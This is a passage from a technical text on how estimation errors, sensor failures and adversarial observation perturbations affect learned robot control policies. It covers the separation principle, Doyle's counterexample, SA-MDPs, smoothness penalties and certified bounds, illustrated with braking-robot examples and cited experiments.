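Feedback keeps the deviation bounded when ρ is below 1, but when ρ is above 1 the deviation grows until the machine hits something or its motors reach their limits. In every row, random errors partly cancel, so they do much less damage than constant ones. Feedback cannot remove a constant estimation error because the controller moves the *estimate* to the target. If the docking robot's position estimate is always 10 cm off, the robot will dock 10 cm from the right place and stay there.

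Even imperfect feedback is far better than none. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to fit two parts together with its own fingers, such as a cap and a bottle. On the physical hand, the policy completed 48 of 60 assemblies across three tasks. When the team replayed finger movements that had succeeded in simulation, without feedback, the hand completed 2 of 60, because small early deviations accumulated until the parts no longer lined up.

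The simple equation holds only near the intended path. A larger deviation can take the machine into states that never occurred in training, so the network has not learned how to act in them. In some of the failed assemblies, a finger had moved into the path of the part. The policy had never learned to move it out of the way, so even a perfect estimate would not have helped by then.

A controller's actions also affect its future estimates. Fu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing*, tested a policy that steered a simulated drone by its estimated position. With perfect estimates, the drone completed every lap on three tracks. As the team added drift to the position, the success rate fell sharply. A drone can correct drift when it sees a gate, as Swift did, but blur or a sharp turn can prevent it from seeing one. A position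 error can therefore put the drone on a course from which it cannot see the gate it needs to correct that error. Fu and colleagues added a reward for keeping the next gate steady in the centre of the image, which encouraged their policy to look where it was flying.

### Estimating first, then controlling as if certain

A designer can treat estimation and control as separate problems in one important case, the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) problem. Its equations of motion are linear, its noise is Gaussian, and its cost is quadratic in the state and the action, like the docking robot's reward with the sign reversed. By the *separation principle*, the best possible controller for this problem is a Kalman filter followed by the rule u = −Kx̂, where x̂ is the state estimate and K is the matrix that would be best if the state were known exactly.

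A one-step example shows why. A robot is at position x, it can move by u, and the cost is (x + u)² + ru². The estimator supplies x̂ with variance P. The expected cost is

(x̂ + u)² + P + ru²

The uncertainty adds P to the cost, but P does not depend on u, so the best move is u = −x̂/(1 + r), the same as if the position were known to be x̂.

Over many steps, the argument also requires that current actions do not affect future uncertainty, which Lee calls the no-dual-effect property. It holds because the Kalman filter's variance equations contain neither commands nor readings. This lets Lee write the total expected cost as a fixed amount plus a squared term, which the rule u = −Kx̂ makes zero.

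A full proof of the separation principle has to account for nonlinear control laws, which would make the signals non-Gaussian. Some early treatments overlooked this, according to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011). The paper also extends the principle to certain kinds of non-Gaussian noise, using the average of the belief instead of the Kalman estimate.

#### Doyle's counterexample

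The separation principle describes what is optimal if the model is right. Engineers use *stability margins* to measure how wrong the model can be before the machine becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the motors' response can differ from the model. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees, with 360° for a full oscillation. When the controller receives the true state, the optimal linear rule always has a phase margin of at least 60° and remains stable if the motors respond half as strongly as expected.

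*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that none of this guarantee remains when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one of which the sensor measures. The designer chooses a weight q on state errors and an assumed strength σ for the random disturbances. The best controller and filter then depend on two numbers, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose the motor responds m times as strongly as the model predicts. One condition for stability is

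1 + (1 − m)fg > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(fg)

If q and σ are both 60, f and g are both 10, and the machine becomes unstable when its motor is just over 1% stronger than the model assumes. Increasing q and σ can make this margin arbitrarily small. The instability arises because the filter uses the model to predict each command's effect. If the motor is stronger than the model assumes, every command adds an error to the estimate, and the next command responds to that error.

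Even moderate settings give poor margins. With q and σ both equal to 1, the note *doyle counterexample* gives a phase margin of 9° for the LQG controller and 61.8° for the same control rule when it uses the true state. An unexpected delay of 0.13 s would use up the 9° margin. A simple conventional controller for the same system has a phase margin of 46°, so the system can be controlled robustly.

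Reinforcement learning does not avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a policy search on a version of Doyle's system, starting from 30,000 random settings. The search knew nothing of Kalman filters, but it still found a fragile controller. Its cost was 8.3% above the optimum, and a motor 1.1% too strong or an extra lag of 0.33° would make it unstable. The reward contained nothing about robustness, so the search had no reason to find a robust controller. (The team did obtain better margins by disturbing the motor commands during training.)

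Fragile systems are also hard to learn from data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the expected extra cost of any algorithm that learns a linear controller from a fixed set of recordings. For variants of Doyle's example, this bound is high unless there is a great deal of data. The bound still applies when the policy is given a longer history of observations, a standard remedy for missing information.

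#### Why most learned policies lack this separation

Most tasks that call for reinforcement learning violate at least one of the LQG conditions. Collisions, for example, violate the condition that cost is quadratic. Suppose the braking robot's distance estimate is 1.6 m, with no delay. If the standard deviation is 0.03 m, driving on is safe for the moment. If it is 0.51 m, as after the five missing readings in the earlier example, there is a 12% chance that the true distance is already below 1.0 m, which is too short for the robot to stop. A policy that receives only the estimate must act the same way in both cases.

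Cameras violate the condition on future uncertainty because what they see depends on the controller's actions, as when the racing drone turned away from a gate. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyses systems in which the action changes how much the sensors reveal about the state. In an extreme case, the action that would be best if the state were known stops the sensor from providing any information. The controller then acts without new information about the state, and policies that avoid that action achieve a lower cost. Depending on the system, the separated design can be the best choice, a mediocre one, or even a local maximum of the cost.

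When disturbances are the worst possible rather than random, the best controller may not split into an estimator and a control rule. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) gives an example in which no part of the best controller corresponds to a state estimate.

A separate estimator can still be a good idea, but testing it alone and testing the policy with perfect information are not enough to show that the two will work well together.

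### How often the braking robot collides

A 0.15 s delay in the sensor data uses up 0.30 m of the braking robot's 0.50 m margin, which leaves 0.20 m for all other errors. Suppose these errors are Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m.

If the error stays constant through the approach, for example because the obstacle's shiny surface causes it, the robot collides whenever the error exceeds 0.20 m. That threshold is two standard deviations, so the robot collides in 2.3% of approaches. An added bias of 0.10 m, perhaps from a badly mounted sensor, reduces the margin to one standard deviation and raises the collision rate to 15.9%.

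Now suppose that the estimate has no bias and its noise is redrawn every 0.1 m of travel, or 20 times a second. The robot starts braking at the first estimate of 1.5 m or less and keeps braking from then on. It has to start by the time the true distance is 1.0 m, so it collides only if every estimate up to that point is above 1.5 m.

| True distance (m) | Average estimate (m) | Chance that the robot does not brake |
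|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.999 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.977 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.841 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.159 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.023 |

The product of the last column is about 0.0015, so the robot collides in about 0.15% of approaches. That is one fifteenth of the rate for a constant error, although each estimate is as accurate as before. Adding the 0.10 m bias raises the rate to 6.5%.

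These figures assume that one reading arrives at exactly 1.0 m. If the last useful reading comes at 1.05 m instead, the rates without bias are 1.3% for redrawn noise and 6.7% for a constant error, which narrows the gap to about a factor of five.

Sensors with the same standard deviation of error can therefore lead to very different accident rates, so an engineer who has only that figure from a data sheet also needs to know how long an error lasts. This is easy to misjudge when readings are filtered, because filtering makes errors smaller but also makes them last longer. The corridor filter described earlier, with a gain of 0.095 and ten readings a second, carries about 90% of each error over to the next estimate. More than a third of an error is left after one second, when the robot has travelled 2 m. For a single approach, the constant-error calculation is therefore closer to the truth than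 the table.

Independent errors are safer than persistent ones for the braking robot, because a single correct reading is enough to stop it. They are more dangerous for a robot that waits at a crossing and sets off at the first reading of "clear". If 1% of readings are falsely clear and the errors are independent, the robot has a 63% chance of setting off wrongly within 100 readings. The chance is only 1% if the same error persists through the whole wait.

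### Random noise and constant offsets in a robot hand

Pei and colleagues compared random and constant errors on a much harder task. Their policy receives the position and direction of both parts from a camera-based tracker, along with the hand's 22 joint angles. During training in simulation, the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to each coordinate of the parts' positions. They then tested the trained policy with larger random noise and, separately, with a constant offset on top of the usual noise. For comparison, they trained a policy that received the joint angles but no information about where the parts were.

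In the task of capping a marker pen, the simulated policies earned these rewards:

| Information about the parts | Reward |
|---|---|
| Estimates with the usual training noise | 1280.1 |
| Random noise of 3 cm | 963.7 |
| Constant offset of 3 cm | 670.9 |
| No estimate | 338.0 |

The offset reduced the policy's reward about twice as much as random noise of the same size did, but a poor estimate was still much better than none. In the syringe task, however, the policy with the larger offsets did worse than the policy without any estimate. A hand can insert a plunger fairly well by touch, but a policy that has learned to use the camera will follow a wrong position even when relying on touch alone would work better.

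The policy's memory probably explains some of its tolerance of random noise. The policy runs 15 times a second, so it can combine many noisy estimates with the history of the finger joints. Pei and colleagues suggest the joint history as the reason, but they did not test its effect separately. An offset shifts every estimate the same way, so the policy can detect it only through contact with the parts.

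Neither test simulates a hand hiding the object it is holding. In a separate experiment, the team kept the parts still and covered them to varying degrees. Most of the tracker's valid estimates stayed within 1.5 cm of the uncovered position, but under heavy occlusion the tracker made large errors or lost the part completely. When the tracker fails briefly on the physical robot, the software repeats the last accepted position for up to 120 frames, or four seconds at the camera's frame rate. If the part moves during that time, the policy receives an outdated position.

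Touch can compensate for larger errors if the policy controls force as well as position. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests in which policies inserted a peg after being given the wrong hole position. The policies had been trained on position errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm. With errors of up to 7.5 mm in either direction, those that controlled force and position still succeeded in nearly 40% of trials, about 10% more than those that controlled position alone. They also broke parts less than half as often. They pressed the peg lightly against the surface and slid it until it found the hole, while the position-only policies kept hitting the surface and lifting off again.

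### When the sensors fail completely

In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues at Cranfield University (2024) compared four well-known learning algorithms on a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal in a 10 m by 10 m maze. Some policies received 20 lidar distances across a half circle and the exact direction and distance of the goal, while others used only a camera. Each maze could contain a square zone, 3, 5 or 7 m wide, in which the lidar readings became very noisy or the camera image went black.

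TD3 and PPO learn a policy directly from experience. Recurrent PPO adds memory, and DreamerV3 also learns a model of how its surroundings behave. The team ran 100 episodes for each test and repeated each set five times. The lidar comparison covers only TD3 and PPO, because recurrent PPO failed to learn with lidar and DreamerV3 offered no advantage there.

| Sensor and algorithm | Training | Success, no failure zone | Success with failure zone |
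|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, TD3 | No failures | 87.2% | 51.4% (7 m) |
| Lidar, PPO | No failures | 83.0% | 35.2% (7 m) |
| Lidar, PPO | 3 m zones | 68.0% | 54.0% (7 m) |
| Camera, DreamerV3 | No failures | 90.8% | 73.2% (3 m) |
| Camera, DreamerV3 | 3 m zones | 86.4% | 80.6% (3 m) |
| Camera, TD3 | No failures | 88.8% | 68.4% (3 m) |
| Camera, TD3 | 3 m zones | 82.4% | 73.2% (3 m) |

Training with sensor failures usually improved performance when the sensors failed but reduced it when they worked. The lidar version of TD3 was an exception and got worse in every test. Recurrent PPO should have been able to retain information from before the camera went dark, but after training with failures it reached only 58.6% in the 3 m zones, compared with 69.2% for ordinary PPO.

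In mazes with a 7 m zone, the lidar PPO policy that trained with failures reached the goal nearly twice as often as the one that trained without them, but it also crashed more than twice as often. The success rates don't show this change in how the robots failed. The team plotted 100 runs of each policy. The policy that trained without failures reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times, and ran out of time in the other 50 runs, often because it stopped moving inside the zone. The policy that trained with failures reached the goal 49 times, crashed 51 times, and never ran out of time.

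The reward explains this. A robot received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a crash, and a small penalty per step that added up to −1 if time ran out. Standing still until the end was therefore penalized about as much as hitting a wall, so even a modest chance of reaching the goal made driving blind the better choice. The camera policies learned something similar. In an empty room with a dark zone around the goal, the PPO policy trained without failures stopped at the edge of the darkness and reached the goal 5 times in 100. The one trained with failures drove in circles in the dark until it ran into the goal, and succeeded 75 times in 100.

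These percentages come from older algorithms and short training runs. The reward would have the same effect on a stronger algorithm, which would only find the risky strategy sooner. Nobody had trained the other policy to stop when its sensors failed. Its cautious behaviour was a response to readings unlike any in its training, and it happened to be harmless in a maze where nothing else moved.

### The best that any policy can do with a given sensor

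A better policy might have prevented some of these crashes, but others were unavoidable because the sensor did not supply enough information. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derived a limit on how well any policy can perform with a given sensor, regardless of the policy's size or training time.

For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two quantities. One is q, the best average reward that a robot could earn without any sensor. The other is the *mutual information* I between the observation and the state, which measures how much a reading reduces the uncertainty about the state. The best achievable average reward, R, must satisfy

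R ln(R/q) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side measures how far R is from q. A sensor that carries little information can raise the reward only slightly above what the controller would get by acting without observations.

Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right side of a corridor, with equal probability, and a sensor reports the correct side 80% of the time. A robot without the sensor gets through half the time, so q = 0.5. The sensor's mutual information is 0.193 nats, and the inequality gives R ≤ 0.8. A robot that always steers away from the reported side achieves R = 0.8, so training cannot improve on that simple policy in this example.

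How much a sensor helps also depends on the task. In a standard test problem, a robot in a row of five cells has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The moves left, right, right lead to the goal from every starting cell. A robot with no working sensor can therefore earn an average of 3.425 out of a possible 5, so a better sensor can improve the result by relatively little.

The team's most practical example is a robot that must choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed pillars. Its reward is 1 for a clear run and 0 for a collision, so the average reward is the probability of passing safely. With a depth sensor that measures along 5 rays, the limit was 0.79. Every policy that uses this sensor must therefore collide in at least 21% of runs. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor passed safely in about 86% of runs, which proves that the denser sensor is better for this task and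 not merely easier to train with. (The calculated limit relies on random samples and holds with 95% confidence.)

For longer tasks, Majumdar and colleagues apply the inequality backwards from the last step to the first. The calculation must consider every sequence of actions, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps, and the set of actions must be finite. It also assumes an accurate statistical model of the sensor. If the real sensor is worse than its model, the true limit is lower than the calculated one. A limit close to 1 shows only that this argument does not rule out a good policy, so it is not evidence of safety.

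### Failure modes

The table lists the main ways in which poor state information leads to unsafe behaviour, with a test that would expose each one.

| What the machine does | Mechanism | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes or turns too late | A persistent error shifts the point at which the policy switches | Hold the error constant for a whole run |
| Wavers between two safe manoeuvres | Noise moves the estimate back and forth across a switch, and the commands cancel out | Start on the boundary between the manoeuvres |
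| Settles in the wrong place | Feedback moves the biased estimate to the target | Measure the final position independently |
| Wanders steadily off course | Action errors add up faster than feedback removes them | Lengthen the run |
| Oscillates or becomes unstable | The estimator's model of the motors or delays is slightly wrong | Change the motor gain and the delay by a few per cent |
| Carries on as normal when the estimate is very uncertain | The policy receives a value without its uncertainty | Interrupt the readings just before a critical decision |
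| Stops or behaves erratically when a sensor fails | The readings are unlike any in training | Switch off each sensor in turn |
| Drives on blindly when a sensor fails | The reward makes stopping as costly as crashing | Count crashes separately from other failures |
| Loses sight of what it needs to see | Its own motion blurs, hides or leaves behind the landmarks | Record the estimation error while the policy is driving |
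| Does worse than it would without the estimate | The policy follows a wrong estimate although other senses contradict it | Compare it with a policy trained without that estimate |
| Keeps failing however long it trains | The sensor carries too little information for the task | Calculate the limit for the sensor |

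## The worst errors a policy can face

Testing a policy with random noise can make it look much more robust than it is. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, used PPO to train the simulated four-legged walker Ant, then added errors to its state readings. Random errors lowered its average return only from 5,381 to 5,329. When the team searched for the most harmful errors within the same size limit, the return fell to −3,107. Random trials seldom produce such errors, because the harm often depends on a particular combination of errors that lasts for many steps.

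### A decision process with an adversary

The standard model of this worst case is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds to the ordinary model a set B(s), which contains every state that the policy might receive when the true state is s. Each step then goes as follows:

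1. The world is in the true state s.
2. An *adversary* picks a state ŝ from B(s).
3. The policy receives ŝ and chooses an action with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The world moves on from s, the true state, and the reward also depends on s.

The adversary is a mathematical device, so the model applies even if no one is tampering with the sensors. Suppose the braking robot's distance error never exceeds ε. Then B(d) contains all distances from d − ε to d + ε, and the worst adversary always reports d + ε, which is a constant bias. With no other errors, the robot never hits the obstacle if ε is 0.49 m, but the worst adversary makes it collide on every approach if ε is 0.51 m. The analysis contains no probabilities, so it cannot show how often such a bias would occur.

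In an SA-MDP, the designer knows only which errors are possible, and the adversary can choose the most damaging one at every step. In a POMDP, by contrast, a very damaging reading has little effect on expected return if it is rare enough.

The SA-MDP also differs from the *robust Markov decision process*, in which the dynamics are uncertain. In that model, a robot always knows its true distance to the obstacle, but its brakes may be weaker or the floor more slippery than expected. In the SA-MDP, the brakes work normally but the robot observes the wrong distance.

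### Finding the worst adversary

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary's state is the true state s, its action is the false state ŝ, and its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The robot's policy becomes part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy's worst-case value, the expected return from state s under this adversary, satisfies

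V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If there are few states, a computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right side repeatedly until the values settle. The ŝ that gives the minimum in each state is the worst adversary's choice there.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), applies this to a small grid with a goal and several traps. The policy was a table of the best action for each cell rather than a neural network. It went straight to the goal when the reported cell was always correct, but repeatedly walked into a trap when the adversary could report a neighbouring cell instead. A more accurate network would not have prevented this, because the policy made no allowance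 for errors in the reported cell.

For machines with continuous states, the 2021 team trained a second neural network as the adversary. A trained adversary can miss the most damaging errors, so a measured "worst-case return" may be higher than the true one.

### A problem with no best policy

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the robot makes one decision. Action a earns 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and action b earns 0 in state A and 1 in state B. The adversary can report either state, regardless of which is true.

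| Policy | Worst reward in A | Worst reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that acts as if its observation is correct earns nothing, because the adversary swaps the two states in the observation. A policy that does the opposite also earns nothing, because the adversary can report the true state. A policy that always takes the same action earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, regardless of what it observes.

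The first four rows list all the deterministic policies, and none of them earns at least 0.5 in both states. The coin flip does, because the adversary can predict the policy but not the result of the flip. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

The coin flip is not optimal either, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy in every state. Let p be the probability that the policy takes action a when the observed state is A, and q the probability when it is B. The worst rewards are min(p, q) in state A and 1 − max(p, q) in state B, which add up to 1 − |p − q| and so never exceed 1. An optimal policy would need a reward of 1 in each state, for a total of 2, so no optimal policy exists. Zhang and colleagues proved both results in 2020 with a three-state example.

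A designer who knows how often each state occurs can still rank the policies by average reward. If A occurs 70% of the time, "always a" earns 0.7 on average and the coin flip earns 0.5. But the coin flip is the better choice if the robot needs some protection in every state.

Li and colleagues use a version of the model in which an optimal robust policy does exist. They restrict B(s) to errors that leave the best action unchanged, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack. They consider this restriction realistic for most practical tasks. It doesn't fit the braking robot well, because it excludes every error that makes driving on look right when the robot should brake, and those errors cause the collisions.

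### How much return a policy can lose

If a policy acts almost the same way for every state in B(s), the adversary can do little harm. The usual measure of how much the policy's actions differ between two states is the *total variation distance*, D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to the same set of actions. If the policy brakes with probability 0.9 in the true state and 0.6 in the reported one, D is 0.3.

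Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper uses this distance to limit the loss. For every starting state, the normal value minus the worst-case value is at most

α × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where α depends only on the discount factor γ and the largest possible reward per step, R_max. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original α was wrong and corrected it to 2R_max/(1 − γ)². They also replaced the maximum over s with an average over the states that the policy visits, which makes the bound tighter.

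Even so, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 20,000 R_max. The return lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no policy can lose more than 200 R_max, and the bound adds information only if the average distance is below 0.01. The braking robot's distance is 1 wherever an error can move the estimate across the 1.5 m threshold. If ε is 0.3 m, that includes all true distances to the obstacle between 1.2 m and 1.8 m, a large part of the approach. The bound therefore allows the maximum loss of 200 R_max, although the robot would stop 0.2 m short of the obstacle. The bound is mainly useful as a guide to training.

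### Smoothness penalties

The bound suggests a simple defence: penalize the policy during training for changing its actions within B(s). The program minimizes

ordinary training loss + λ × average over visited states of the largest change within B(s)

where the designer chooses the weight λ. Zhang and colleagues measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easier to compute than D and limits it, since D ≤ √(KL/2). If a policy draws its action from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared change in the average action divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.5 m/s², an error that changes the average braking command by 0.2 m/s² gives a divergence of 0.08, so D is at most 0.2.

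To find the largest change, the program can search B(s) step by step, which may miss the maximum, or calculate outer limits on the network's output, which are sure to include the maximum but are often too wide. Training with random noise takes less computation, but it prepares a policy for typical errors and may not prepare it for the worst ones.

The weight λ matters a great deal, and designers usually set it by trial and error. Andam and colleagues treat robustness as a constraint instead. Their method raises λ while the policy's worst-case return is below a required level and lowers λ once the return reaches that level. They also show that two other popular penalties limit the same loss if the designer adds a term for the change in actions, which helps explain why combined penalties had worked better in earlier experiments.

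A smoothness penalty cannot correct every fault. Moving the braking threshold from 1.5 m to 2.0 m would let the robot tolerate an overestimate of 1.0 m instead of 0.5 m, but the policy would switch just as abruptly, so the penalty alone gives no reason to make the change.

### Training against a learned adversary

An adversary in the training loop does give such a reason, because the robot then collides and loses reward. ATLA, a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, first holds the policy fixed and trains the adversary to lower the return. It then holds the adversary fixed, trains the policy to raise the return, and repeats both steps.

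While the adversary is fixed, its false reports follow a fixed rule, so the policy faces a POMDP and can benefit from past observations and actions. In the team's experiments, policies with a learned memory were often more robust than those without. A robot that remembers its last ten distance estimates can notice that the newest one doesn't fit the others, unless the adversary has shifted them all by the same amount.

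The alternation can be unstable. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, found that when the adversary kept adapting, the policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly deterministic actions. Ahmed therefore calculated the training errors from a fixed copy of an earlier policy.

The designer must also decide how strong the adversary should be. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can recover from large errors in an open field but not on a narrow bridge. If the adversary hides the robot's position on the bridge, no policy can get it across, and the robot learns nothing useful. The paper's method adjusts the adversary's strength in each state so that a policy can still achieve a chosen share of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal return.

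The tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Policies trained with one fixed error size performed well at that size but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random during training made policies robust to a wider range of sizes. The adaptive method, with a share of 0.6, achieved higher reward than either alternative at every error size tested and without errors. These results come from three training runs per setting on a single machine.

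### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A controller can also allow for errors when it acts. It keeps track of every state consistent with its observations and actions so far, finds each action's lowest predicted return across those states, and takes the action whose lowest return is highest. With ε = 0.5 m, the braking robot acts on the shortest possible distance, so a single estimate of 1.5 m triggers the brakes.

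Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) examined this rule in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. An existing method used worst-case reasoning in both training and operation, and they separated the two uses. In 500 training runs on a 25-cell grid, most of the protection came from using the rule in operation. With the same learned values, the worst-case rule gave a higher minimum return than the ordinary rule in 89.6% of the runs. A designer therefore cannot get most of this protection by using worst-case reasoning only in training and then installing a controller that needs less computation.

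The rule was also extremely cautious. The robot lost 1 point per step, gained 10 for reaching a gold cell and lost 10 for reaching a bomb cell. Without errors, an ordinary policy averaged 7.35 points, while the worst-case rule averaged −687 because the robot was still wandering after 1,000 steps in about 70% of its episodes. The robot could usually have been in any of three or four positions, and near the bomb every route to the gold looked dangerous from at least one of them. In 268 of the 500 runs, the return was lower without errors than under any of the 21 trained adversaries.

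The size of the errors explains much of this. An error of one cell is large on a grid five cells wide. In a continuous version, errors could be at most a twentieth of the width. When there were no errors, the worst-case rule averaged 3.7 points there, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary policy. Against an adversary matched to each policy, the worst-case rule averaged 2.0 and the ordinary policy −20.8.

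### Certified lower bounds

Tests against an adversary show only what that adversary managed to do. A *certificate* is a calculated lower bound on the return that holds for every error within a stated limit. The usual method, *randomized smoothing*, deliberately adds Gaussian noise to the policy's input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an error of size ε only shifts the noisy input slightly. The total variation distance between the shifted and unshifted distributions is at most

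2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

Suppose a smoothed braking policy with σ = 0.2 m stops safely in 99% of simulated approaches. An error of 0.1 m in one estimate gives a distance of 0.20, so the policy still stops safely in at least 79%. Larger σ improves this guarantee but makes the policy's input worse. (In practice the 99% is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs, so the calculation also needs a statistical margin.)

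In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extended such certificates from the average return to a measure that also penalizes variable returns. They then looked for training methods that raise the certified bound. In three simulated tasks, moderately risk-averse training generally raised it, especially for large errors, but very risk-averse training lowered it again.

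In one of their tasks, for example, a controller must decide when to repair a machine that is gradually wearing out. A repair costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. Risk-averse controllers repair earlier, so a small error in the measured wear is less likely to delay a repair until it is too late. But past a certain point, the extra repairs cost more than they save. The braking robot makes the same trade-off when it sets its threshold.

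To make the calculation manageable, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary changes only the first observation. They argue that this error still affects everything that follows. But for a robot that starts 5 m from an obstacle, one wrong reading at the start is almost harmless, while a constant offset, which the certificate does not cover, can cause a collision. The certificate also bounds only an average over many runs, so it cannot rule out a collision in any particular run. Ruling that out would require something like a safety filter.

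A policy can have a strong certificate and still perform badly. Ahmed trained one policy mainly to increase the size of error under which its smoothed version would provably keep the same action. It had the largest certified error size of the five policies tested, 0.207 on average compared with 0.088 for the ordinary policy, but its success rate without errors was only 57.5%, compared with the ordinary policy's 95.8%.

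### What robustness costs in normal operation

In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Ant and three other simulated machines. Each cell below gives the average return without errors, followed by the lowest average return across six kinds of error.

| Machine | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
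| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training purely for the worst case reduced the normal return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the training process, because in their version of the model the best normal policy is also the best robust policy. A strong adversary sharply lowers the return of most policies close to a good one, so small improvements rarely lead to the good policy. In a simple two-state example, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

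Their own method, BARPO, uses a milder adversary, which looks for the errors that change the policy's actions most instead of those that reduce its return most. It also mixes in some ordinary training. BARPO had the best worst-case return on all four machines and lost at most 7% of the ordinary policy's normal return. Much of the normal return lost to worst-case training was therefore avoidable. The braking robot's loss is unavoidable, because a robot that must tolerate larger overestimates has to brake earlier even when its sensor is perfect.

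In Ahmed's experiments, there was also little conflict between withstanding errors and performing well without them. Four simulated robots shared a policy and had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, each seeing only the cells nearby. The ordinary policy's success rate was 95.8% without errors but 2.5% in the worst of 21 tests. Training on harmful errors with smoothness penalties raised the worst result to 59.2%, and adding a term from randomized smoothing raised it to 77.5%. Success without errors stayed at 95% or above.

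How robust a policy appears also depends on the method used to search for errors. The 2.5% came from a simple one-step search. A ten-step search with the same error limit left the ordinary policy with 72.5%, even after five attempts, so an engineer who had used only that search would have thought the policy fairly robust.

### Do these errors resemble real ones?

Most of this research defines B(s) by a *norm*, which usually means that each number in the input may change by at most ε. Fog, drift and dropout do not fit this definition well. Fog, for example, changes a whole image in a consistent way, so a car whose policy withstands every small change to individual pixels could still hit a pedestrian its camera cannot see.

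Experiments with images support this objection. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even fairly large pixel changes leave pedestrians where they are. They instead tested errors that change an image's meaning but keep it realistic, such as removing the pedestrians from a street scene. One strongly defended policy for Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under norm-bounded errors, 21.8 when objects changed within otherwise correct images, and 10.6 when the false images formed a consistent sequence of their own. In a driving simulator, errors of this last kind reduced the score from 40.3 to 6.2 or less for all five defences.

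Ordinary faults can also mislead a policy in the way these carefully designed images do. An object detector that misses a pedestrian, for example, has much the same effect as an image without the pedestrian. Simple mechanical faults can matter too. In the Freeway tests, rotating the image by one degree, as a slightly crooked camera would, changed the policy's action in 27% of steps, while the norm-bounded errors changed it in at most about 10%.

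The objection is weaker when the policy receives named quantities. A limit of 0.3 m on the distance error covers bias, drift and delay, as long as their total stays within that limit. An SA-MDP also allows any set B(s), including one in which an obstacle at 1.5 m may be reported as absent. In practice, however, the penalties and certificates need sets that a computer can search or bound efficiently, and a designer has to know which faults to include.

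Norm-bounded training may also help with errors it was not designed for. Ahmed's 21 tests included random noise and missing parts of the input, and the average success rate over all of them rose from 73.3% to 94.8%. That average includes ten tests with deliberately harmful errors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the more natural errors.

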